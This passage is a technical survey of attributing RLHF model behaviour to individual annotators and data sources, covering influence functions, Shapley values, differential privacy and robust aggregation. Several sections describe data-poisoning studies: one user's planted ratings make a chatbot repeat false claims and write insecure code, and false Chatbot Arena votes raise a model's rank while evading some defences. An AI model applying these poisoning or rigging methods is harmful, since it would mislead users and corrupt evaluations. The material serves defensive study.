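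The nearest work to a full removal test treats whole datasets as sources. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) calculates each dataset's Shapley value, which is the average change in a chosen result when that dataset is added to every possible combination of the others. This avoids the problem with Firms X and Y, where removing one firm at a time gives each a value of zero. Whichever firm's records are added first create the brevity gap of 1.39, and the second firm's records add nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each firm a value of 0.69.

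The drawback is that each combination of sources needs its own training run. n sources have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so 10 datasets would require 1,023 runs, and the 40 InstructGPT contractors about a trillion. Tamine and colleagues reduce this to one run per source by training on the datasets one after another with methods such as DPO. At each stage, the penalty is for drifting from the previous stage's model, not from the original one. Under ideal conditions, each source then changes the relative log-probabilities of two responses by a fixed amount, regardless of what came before. A developer can therefore train a separate model on each source and add up the changes to estimate the effect of any combination. The resulting values depend on the reward model used for scoring, so they describe a source's contribution to one chosen measure of quality.

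These values also depend on the training method. If a developer trained on Firm X's records and then on Firm Y's in this way, Firm Y's would add another 1.39 to the brevity gap, even though both firms' annotators split 80/20. Removing Firm Y would then halve the gap. If the model were trained on all the records together, removing Firm Y would have no effect. Values calculated for one kind of training may therefore be wrong for the other.

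## Estimating each annotator's effect without retraining

Testing the effect of removing each MultiPref annotator would take 681 training runs. An influence function, which estimates the effect of deleting one record, needs only one trained model. Adding up the estimates for one person's records approximates that person's influence. Huang and colleagues used this method to find decisive votes in Chatbot Arena, where they fit only 64 scores. A reward model with billions of parameters requires further approximations.

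### Deriving the estimate

Let θ (theta) stand for all the parameters of a reward model, and ℓᵢ(θ) for the logarithmic penalty on comparison i. Training looks for the θ that makes the total penalty L(θ) as small as possible. At that point the gradient of L, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter, is zero:

∇L(θ) = 0

Now give comparison i slightly more weight by adding ε × ℓᵢ(θ) to the total. The best θ moves until the new gradient is zero:

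∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast it moves:

H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. By the chain rule, any result f that depends on the parameters changes at the rate −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Deleting the comparison lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so ε is −1. Extending the straight line that far gives

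estimated change in f after deleting comparison i = ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

The last factor, ∇ℓᵢ, is the pull that one comparison exerts on the parameters. It is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is smaller when many other comparisons constrain them. ∇f is the sensitivity of the result to each parameter.

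Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, and the model has a single parameter, the score gap between the two. The fitted gap is 1.39, and H is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 16. Each choice of the long answer has a pull of 0.8, so deleting one should raise the gap by 0.8/16, or 0.050. Refitting the model without that choice raises it by 0.051. Deleting a choice of the short answer should lower the gap by 0.2/16, or 0.0125, and refitting lowers it by 0.0126.

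### Making the calculation affordable

The inverse Hessian is the hardest part to compute. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B using low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of all 8 billion. That still left about 42 million parameters to train. A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so this one would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, and storing it would take roughly 7,000 terabytes.

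Researchers have found several ways around this. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) raised the size of the largest models studied from 300 million parameters to 52 billion. Min and colleagues started from *DataInf* (2023), a method suited to low-rank adaptation. Apart from a constant factor, it replaces the inverse Hessian with

(1/λ) × the average over all comparisons of [I − vvᵀ/(λ + vᵀv)]

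Here v is one comparison's gradient, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Each term in the average is the exact inverse of a matrix that is easy to invert. DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average of the matrices, which would generally give a different result. For example, the average of the inverses of 2 and 4 is 0.375, while the inverse of their average is about 0.33. This approximation reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients.

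Storing the gradients is the next problem, because each one takes 160 megabytes. Min and colleagues shuffle a gradient's entries, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, split them into 65,536 equal bins, and add up the entries in each bin. The random signs make unrelated entries cancel on average, so dot products stay roughly the same. Each gradient shrinks to 256 kilobytes, and 100,000 of them need 24 gigabytes instead of 15.6 terabytes. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. In the flattery experiment described below, the estimates with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93.

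That correlation shows that compression loses little, but it doesn't show that DataInf is accurate. Min and colleagues note that DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer, and that computing exact influence for comparison is infeasible at this scale. They judged the method by whether it could find labels they had tampered with.

### Finding biased labels

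They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and altered the labels for two experiments. In one, they flipped 984 labels (6.56%) so that the longer response won. In the other, they flipped about 625 (4.17%) to favour the response that two AI models rated as more flattering. They trained a reward model on each altered dataset and estimated how much each comparison increased the model's penalty on a separate validation set. The validation set for length had 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter response had won, and the one for flattery had 171 in which the less flattering response had won.

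Influence functions gave a randomly chosen flipped label a more harmful score than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery. Four other scoring methods, such as checking how unsure the reward model was about each label, did so only 53% to 62% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as judges, detected fewer flipped labels than influence functions at the same rate of false alarms.

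These results are good for ranking suspicious labels, but not for deciding which ones are wrong. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the length flips also flags about a third of the untouched labels, which gives roughly 790 correct flags and 4,700 false alarms. For flattery, the same threshold flags about half of the untouched labels.

Some of those false alarms may be biases already in the data. To check, Min and colleagues repeated the length analysis on the original labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 most harmful comparisons and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. They considered 47 of the flagged labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call, compared with 13 wrong among the random ones. In the flattery analysis, they considered 55 of the flagged labels and 33 of the random ones wrong. "Wrong" here means only that these four people preferred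 the other response. Since they disagreed with a third of the random labels in the flattery analysis, some of those cases are probably honest disagreement.

Preferring the more agreeable response is not always an error. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded 18,060 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset. The preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of them and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. A validation set that includes only comparisons won by the less flattering response could therefore count against annotators who had good reason to prefer agreement.

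Min and colleagues also checked whether acting on the estimates had the predicted effect. They flipped the most harmful 9.84% of labels in the altered length dataset and retrained. Accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on validation comparisons where the shorter response had won, but fell from 45% to 38% on those where the longer response had won.

### A simulated expert

Their last experiment simulates two annotators, Alice and Bob. Each gives a response a total score by weighting its HelpSteer2 ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, gives verbosity a weight of −0.33, while one version of Bob gives it +3. Suppose one response is rated 4, 4, 1 and 1, and another is rated 3, 4, 2 and 3. Alice prefers the first by 6.1 to 4.9, and this version of Bob prefers the second by 22.5 to 14.5.

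Bob labelled 8,218 comparisons and Alice labelled 432. On average across five versions of Bob, Alice would have agreed with 73% of his labels. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels, estimated how each label affected the model's fit to Alice's labels, and split Bob's labels into a more helpful half and a more harmful half. They then gave Bob the weights that best separated the two halves. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy on Alice's labels rose by 2.2%.

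No people took part, and real annotators can't simply replace the weights they use to judge responses. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an expert and a non-expert might rate the same response differently for correctness, which the simulation doesn't allow. If the method did work with people, it would concentrate influence. None of Alice's labels enter the training data, so her label share is zero, like that of someone who writes guidelines, yet her preferences would shape every label Bob gives afterwards.

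### From records to annotators

Min and colleagues scored individual comparisons, but influence can also be estimated for groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that a group's estimated influence on a prediction is the sum of its members' estimates. They calculated this sum for each crowdworker's examples in MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. The number of examples a person had written did not predict their influence on test performance, and some people's examples improved performance on one genre of text while lowering it on another.

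Label share is sometimes a better guide. In another dataset, where simple rules labeled the text automatically, Koh and colleagues found that rules covering more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not.

An auditor could turn these sums into a concentration measure by dividing the absolute value of each annotator's total by the sum of all the absolute values, then computing the HHI of the resulting shares. This measure combines known parts for illustration and is not an established index. Suppose four annotators each judge 100 comparisons between a short and a long answer, and the auditor is interested in the score gap in favour of the short one. The annotators choose the short answer 240 times out of 400, so the gap is ln(240/160), or 0.41.

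| Annotator | Label share | Short answers chosen | Estimated contribution to the gap | Influence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90 | +0.31 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 50 | −0.10 | 17% |
| 4 | 25% | 40 | −0.21 | 33% |

A positive contribution means the gap would shrink without that person. The effective number of sources is 4 by label share and 2.6 by influence share.

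Annotator 2 has no net influence because their 60 choices of the short answer raise the gap by 0.25 in total and their 40 choices of the long answer lower it by 0.25. If an auditor took absolute values before adding up each person's records, all four shares would lie between 22% and 27%, and annotator 1 would have the smallest. That method measures the total size of each person's effects, regardless of direction. Adding the signed effects first is better for estimating what would have happened if a person had not taken part.

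The estimates are too small, but by similar proportions. Refitting without annotator 1 reduces the gap by 0.41, compared with an estimate of 0.31, and the other nonzero estimates are also about a quarter too low. The influence shares therefore hardly change, and the effective number is still 2.6. Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. For each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 different groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the records, and compared the estimated effects with those from retraining. The rank correlations were 0.89 to 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small.

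This measure also has a blind spot exactly where concentration is greatest. The derivation started from a point where the gradients of all the comparisons add up to zero. It follows that the estimated contributions of all annotators to any result also add up to zero, as they do in the table. One annotator's contribution can never exceed the others' combined, so no influence share can be above 50% and the effective number can't fall below 2. With only two annotators, each always gets exactly half, even if one of them supplied 99% of the labels. (A penalty on large parameter values, or stopping training early, makes these limits approximate.)

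The estimate can miss an annotator's effect entirely. In the made-up dataset of 1,000 comparisons, annotator P supplied all 20 about recommending a doctor. P's 16 choices in favour of the recommendation each pull the score gap up by 0.2, and the 4 against it each pull it down by 0.8. These pulls cancel out, so P's estimated influence is zero, although removing P's records would eliminate the whole gap of 1.39. According to Koh and colleagues' analysis, the estimate falls furthest short when few of the remaining records bear on the same feature, as happens here. An auditor could guard against this by calculating each annotator's share of the labels on each topic, and retraining without anyone who supplied most of the comparisons on a topic.

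### Averaging over many subsets

Another remedy is to compare the full dataset with many smaller ones, including the empty one. *Data Shapley* (2019) does this by calculating each source's Shapley value. A source can be a single record or any set of records, such as all those from one annotator. *Data Shapley* shows that its formula is the only one, up to a constant, that meets three conditions for fair valuation, and that the change after removing one source does not meet them.

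With four annotators, annotator 1 could join eight possible groups: the empty group, three individuals, three pairs, and all three others together. The Shapley value gives each group size the same total weight, so the empty group gets a quarter of the weight. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposes weighting every group equally, which reduces the empty group's share to an eighth. With 40 annotators, equal weighting would put nearly all the weight on groups containing about half of the others.

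| Annotator | Influence estimate | Removal and refitting | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | +0.41 | +1.00 | +0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.45 | −0.51 |

The Shapley values add up to the 0.41 gap because the method always divides the full difference between using all the sources and using none. Annotator 1 now has 58% of the total absolute value, which influence functions could not have shown. P would get the full 1.39 under either method.

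Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the total, which makes them harder to read as shares of a behaviour, but they are more stable across training runs. *Data Banzhaf* reports that randomness in training can make the same valuation method rank sources differently from one run to the next, and that Banzhaf's equal weighting is more robust to this randomness than Shapley values or removing one source at a time.

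Measuring the effects of four annotators requires only 15 fitted models, but larger numbers of sources require a shortcut. Tamine and colleagues use one that trains a single model per source. They tested it on nine sources within UltraFeedback, which would otherwise have required 511 training runs. Their reconstructed models differed from models trained on the same combinations of sources by no more than twice the difference between repeated training runs. Each source's values were broadly similar whichever of three reward models they used for scoring, though ShareGPT and UltraChat stood apart from the other sources under one of them.

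Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that small, reasonable changes to how one scores a group of sources can substantially shift the values this whole family of methods produces, and that people can easily exploit this to move credit between records. An auditor can limit the first problem by publishing values under several scoring rules. The second is more serious if annotators' pay or a developer's reputation depends on the values.

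### How far to trust the estimates

Influence functions also depend on the choice of result. When Min and colleagues replaced their validation set of short winning responses with one of long winning responses, the chance of a flipped label scoring as more harmful than an untouched one fell from 80% to 20%. With a validation set from HelpSteer2, it was 62%. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes the usual approach for treating the validation set as an oracle. Whoever assembles that set affects which annotators look harmful, even if the set is small. Min and colleagues found that about 50 comparisons were enough for accurate detection.

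This objection is weaker against a measure of concentration than against a list of bad annotators, at least if the result is a score gap. Measuring the gap in favour of long answers instead of short ones reverses the sign of every estimate but not its size, so the influence shares stay the same. Reversing the preferences in a validation set can change the shares, because comparisons the model predicted correctly become ones it gets wrong, which count for more in the penalty's gradient. Changing the topics could change the shares completely, as with P, so an auditor should report concentration for several results.

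The mathematics also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers often stop fine-tuning before that. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason influence functions performed poorly in most settings, along with errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and the fact that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Their conclusion and Min and colleagues' results seem to conflict because the two papers tested different things. Estimating an influence share is much more demanding than finding flipped labels, because the relative sizes must be right after adding up thousands of estimates, whereas flipped labels can be found if most of them rank above most of the others.

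The best evidence on such sums comes from simple models. Koh and colleagues used logistic regression and could still construct cases where the estimated effect of a group had the wrong sign. Neural networks add complications. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tested only small GPT-2 models, chose phenomena that plausibly depend on specific training examples and still found that interactions between examples played a considerable role. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites findings that estimates vary with the random starting point of training, and that data from early and late in training have outsized effects. An annotator could therefore appear influential just because of when their work was used in training.

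### From the reward model to the language model

All of Min and colleagues' estimates concern the reward model, and reinforcement learning can greatly magnify an error in them. In the four-annotator example, suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives short and long answers equally often. With everyone's feedback, the optimal language model gives the short answer 98% of the time. The influence estimate implies that this would fall to 72% without annotator 1. But refitting the reward model shows that the reward gap between the two answers would disappear, so the true figure is 50%.

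Applying influence functions to the reinforcement learning step is harder because the model generates its own training examples. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains that computing the gradients normally requires generating new responses from the model, which takes a lot of computation. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each response generated during training by its influence and filters out the unhelpful ones. These scores trace a behaviour only to the model's own responses, so an auditor would also have to trace each response's reward back to the annotators.

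Even the first of these steps may be unreliable. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tested whether gradient methods could find the responses that taught it to do this. Ranking training steps by gradient size, regardless of the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Attempts to identify individual responses gave inconsistent results across runs. Retraining gave much clearer results in a closely matched earlier experiment, where removing the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

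DPO avoids the extra step because it trains the language model directly on comparisons, but influence may still be spread too thinly to find in individual records. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the researchers found no overt examples of this behaviour in the training data. They removed up to 60,000 of the most suspect comparisons, using an attribution method that works for other behaviours, but the rate barely changed.

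The source mattered far more than any single record. In much of the data, the preferred response always came from one large model, and the rejected response came from a small model that gave in to users much less often. Training on that part alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses were always preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

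## Planted feedback, and provable limits on one contributor

Blank and colleagues knew that the labels caused the change they saw because they had swapped the labels themselves. A planted-feedback experiment applies the same idea to a single contributor. Researchers create one person's ratings, mix them with ordinary feedback, and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. Any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs is the effect of the planted ratings. The experiment measures how much influence one contributor could have, but not how much any contributor has had on a real product.

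### One user's ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) tested whether one ordinary user could change what a chatbot tells everyone. The simulated user could write prompts and rate the model's responses up or down, but could not edit the responses or reach the training system. The planted ratings rewarded responses that contained a false claim or insecure code.

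Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained with KTO, a method that learns directly from good-or-bad ratings of individual responses. In the standard setup, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were planted. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback and stood in for ratings from ordinary users, although GPT-4 had produced them.

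After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% or 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model also chose insecure code 53% of the time and wrote it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

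The effect on answers to open-ended questions about the animal and the news was much weaker. The model gave its usual answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the planted claims in 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has, such as writing careless code, is easier than overriding facts it has learned.

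The size of the effects also depended on the training method. The effects persisted under both KTO and DPO, according to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *LLM Hypnosis*, but were far smaller with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report DPO figures of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, but it is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the untrained model.

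### Why ordinary feedback did not dilute the attack

In the financial-news experiment, the number of planted ratings mattered more than their proportion. Their effect became statistically significant at about 100 ratings. Even with 10,000 ordinary ratings for every 100 planted ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time.

If each of those 10,000 ratings had come from a different person, the attacker's label share would have been 1% and the effective number of sources about 5,100. The feedback would have looked widely dispersed by any index of label shares. Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that the planted ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on unrelated topics push in other directions and do not cancel them. Annotator P, with 2% of the labels, caused most of the doctor recommendations for the same reason.

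These results depend on every rating entering training at full strength. A company might filter out suspicious ratings, limit how many it accepts from each user, or combine user ratings with other signals. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. Their largest background set was also tiny compared with the feedback a popular chatbot receives.

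Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on a million messages from the company's chatbot to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. The researchers tried to filter out reactions that penalised appropriate refusals, but this helped only slightly, so they applied no major filtering and left adversarial examples in the data.

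They relied instead on a separate safety score to counter the bias against refusals. When they trained the language model, they gave the heart score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, the helpfulness score 0.7, and the safety score 0.3. The helpfulness and safety scores could also dilute the effect of planted hearts. However, the researchers had made hearts more prominent in the reward model's training data. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, but messages with hearts made up 10% of the data, so each one had about 110 times the weight of a message without a heart.

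Two hundred planted hearts would be 0.2% of the positive examples in such a dataset. Hillel and colleagues trained language models directly on ratings, without a separate reward model or competing scores, so their results do not settle whether 200 hearts would be enough.

### False votes on a leaderboard

Planted ratings can also change a ranking of models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated dishonest voting in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. They added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, not to the live site. A few hundred false votes could raise a model's position, but large gains took many more. With 20,000 false votes, about 1% of the total, the promoted models rose by about 10 places on average.

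A strategy that used only comparisons involving the promoted model gained about four places. The better strategies also used votes between other models. This works because the Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can slightly change the position of a third.

That test assumed the attacker always knew which models were competing, although the site hides their names until after the vote. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 genuine votes, the attacker had to guess, and the average gain was three to five places. Adding 100,000 genuine votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

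Most of the large gains were far from the top, such as a rise from 92nd place to 82nd. They therefore don't measure how secure the leader's position was, which Huang and colleagues tested by deleting genuine votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues tested several defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. A statistical test for unusual voting caught some other strategies, but a modified attack usually escaped it and lost less than 15% of its gain.

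Min, Pang and colleagues also tried discarding any vote that contradicted a model's past win rate. Under the strictest version, the best strategies still raised a model by six or seven places. The rule would also discard honest votes for lower-rated models, including votes like the two that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' study. Min, Pang and colleagues first told the site's operators about the problem in September 2024, so its defences may have changed since.

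### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

If a planted attack fails, a cleverer one might still succeed. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that covers every possible attack of a given kind. It was designed to prevent anyone from using the result to work out what a person contributed, so the training procedure must ensure that no contributor can change the result very much.

Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in the data of one person, and M is a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure has user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes O,

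Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

An outcome could be that the model repeats a false claim in most of its answers. Changing all of one person's data can multiply the probability of that outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter limit. If the outcome would otherwise have had a 1% chance, and we ignore δ, the limits are:

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible chance |
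|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

In the last row, 2,981 times 1% is more than 100%, so the limit comes from applying the same rule to the chance that the outcome does *not* happen. That chance can shrink by a factor of at most 2,981.

The guarantee is an upper bound on a contributor's influence, and the actual influence may be far smaller. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds noise only when fitting the reward model. Anything a developer then does with that reward model keeps the same ε, as long as the later steps do not use the protected records again. Reinforcement learning can magnify the error in an influence estimate, but it does not weaken this upper bound.

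### Why a limit per record is not enough

Much of the research protects one record at a time. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters this way in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*. Their guarantee covers only a change in which response the annotator preferred in a single comparison.

Such a guarantee weakens quickly as one person contributes more records. Changing one record multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). In the earlier example of 200 annotators, the 20 prolific ones supplied 4,000 comparisons each. With ε at 0.01 per record, each of them has a personal ε of 40 and a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is effectively no limit. An occasional annotator with 111 comparisons has a personal ε of 1.11 and a factor of about 3.

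A developer could instead choose an ε for each person and divide it among that person's records. The usual way to protect a label is to flip it at random, keeping the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). With ε at 8, a person's only record keeps its true label 99.97% of the time. If the person has 50 records, each gets an ε of 0.16 and keeps its true label only 54% of the time.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that the error bound for this approach grows as each person contributes more. They propose a method that averages each person's effect on the model before adding noise. When people have many records each, the bounds on the reward model's error change as follows:

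| Change in the data | Random flipping | Averaging by person |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many records per person | Error doubles | Error halves |
| Four times as many people | Error halves | Error falls to a quarter |

The proof assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features and that the loss function has a shape that neural network losses generally lack. Even then, the upper bound exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor that grows with the number of features.

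### What the guarantee costs

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. For one task, they used data from 2,500 users, with 10 records each, to train a model to write positive film reviews. For the other, they used data from 1,800 users, with 50 records each, to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Their method outperformed the other user-level methods on both tasks.

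However, with ε at 3, no private method produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the starting model's more than half the time. The noise had more than cancelled the benefit of the feedback. Raising ε to 8 increased the new method's win rate on Gemma from 39% to 63%, but an ε of 8 gives very little formal protection, as the last row of the table of limits shows. No setting in these experiments gave a fairly meaningful guarantee and still left the feedback useful.

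Concentrated feedback makes the trade-off worse. When the same number of comparisons came from a tenth as many people, with 50 each instead of 5, the method needed 3.3 times as much noise at an ε of 3.

The method also removes unusual people. In each round of training, it compares the average change that each person's labels would make to the model. It ignores anyone whose average isn't close to the averages of at least half the people sampled, and it stops training if the group as a whole disagrees too much. It could therefore ignore a specialist who is right about something most annotators get wrong.

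User-level privacy has several gaps as a defence. Zhang and colleagues' definition covers a person's labels but treats the prompts as fixed and public, while the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study also wrote the prompts. The defence also depends on where the noise is added. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) considers corruption both before and after labels are randomly flipped. If annotators' own devices do the flipping, a dishonest annotator can skip it.

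The guarantee is also weaker for groups. If 20 people at one firm each have an ε of 3, the firm has an ε of 60. One person with several accounts gains influence in the same way. The guarantee doesn't restrict the people who write labelling guidelines, since they have no records of their own.

### Capping contributions

The simplest limit is a cap on how many records each person can supply, like OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT. In the 200-person example, a cap of 500 comparisons per person would raise the effective number of people from 31 to about 125, but it would discard 70,000 of the 100,000 comparisons.

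Caps and differential privacy work well together. If ε is 0.01 per record, a cap of 100 records per person keeps each person's ε at or below 1. But a cap by itself limits a contributor's share of the labels, not their influence. A cap of 200 would have let through every planted rating in Hillel and colleagues' standard experiment. The same cap would exclude 800 judgments from an honest specialist who had judged 1,000 questions about drug interactions, and there might be nobody else to judge those 800 questions.

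### Robust aggregation

Robust methods try to reduce the effect of bad labels without limiting how many each person supplies. Some take a label's topic into account. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a false label can have a large effect when few other comparisons bear on the same feature, and proposes a weighting scheme to control this. This would address the weakness that annotator P illustrates. But if P is a doctor and the recommendations are correct, giving sparse comparisons less weight weakens the only good evidence on that question.

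Other methods assess the annotators themselves. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator a trust score that can be negative, in which case training treats the annotator's choices as evidence for the opposite. This makes even a consistent liar's choices useful. The method assumes one correct set of preferences and a reliable majority of annotators. If most of them are wrong, the model may learn the reverse of what the developer wanted. The authors also acknowledge that reversing a dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority view.

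### Removing the reason to lie

Annotators might also exaggerate their preferences to get a model they like better. A training method is *strategy-proof* if misreporting never gets an annotator a model they like better, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategy-proof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

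One of their proofs uses an example like this. Annotator 1 cares only about brevity and annotator 2 only about safety warnings. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warnings. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike warnings as much as annotator 2 likes them, A's total falls to 0.5, B's stays at 0.75, and B wins. The lie raises annotator 1's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers annotator 2's from 0.5 to 0.

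*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes that developers charge people for the harm they cause to others. Annotator 1 would pay 0.5 for the lie and be left with 0.25, less than they would get by being honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments, any strictly strategy-proof method with k annotators can do k times worse than the best possible model. With 40 annotators, such a method achieves only 2.5% of the possible benefit in the worst case. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which shows that either one fixed person always decides or the choice is always between the same two options, so a developer trying to stop one person from manipulating the result could end up giving one person complete control.

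Choosing that person at random is fairer because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this "random dictatorship" as its main example of a strategy-proof rule, meaning one where nobody gains by lying. But each model reflects only one person's preferences.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model for each annotator and taking the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose nine annotators give no weight to recommending a doctor and a tenth gives it a weight of 1.39. The average is 0.14 and the median is zero. If the tenth annotator claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises to 10, but the median stays at zero.

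Under their assumptions, the most anyone can gain by lying halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons. Everyone must judge a wide enough range of responses for the developer to estimate their preferences, and part of the error bound grows with the number of annotators. To keep that part constant, doubling the number of people requires four times as many comparisons from each.

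### The cost to a lone expert

The next table compares how these limits would affect an attacker who plants 200 ratings and an honest expert who supplies 20 correct ones, both on topics that other annotators rarely judge.

| Limit | Attacker | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 records | Keeps 100 | Keeps all 20 |
| User-level differential privacy | Limited by a factor of e^ε | Limited by the same factor |
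| Less weight on sparse topics | Loses influence | Loses influence |
| Median of personal reward models | No effect if most people are neutral | No effect if most people are neutral |
| Random dictatorship with k people | Decides everything with probability 1/k | Decides everything with probability 1/k |

Only the cap favours the expert, and it would not if the expert had also supplied 200 ratings. The other limits treat the two alike because the records alone do not show who is right. A developer could find out by asking a second, independent expert to judge the same comparisons. If the experts agree, the developer has more reason to keep the judgments, and the topic no longer depends on one person.

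## Acceptance and satisfaction scores and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also judge models by how ordinary users respond to them. A satisfaction rate is the number of positive ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, divided by the total number of ratings. Tools that suggest code as a programmer types are commonly measured by their acceptance rate. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines this as the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, where pressing the tab key counts as accepting.

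Both rates average over events, not people, so someone who gives 40 ratings counts 40 times and someone who gives none isn't counted.

### A satisfaction rate for 1,000 users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, who rate its responses as follows:

| Users | Ratings each | Total ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 200 (40%) |
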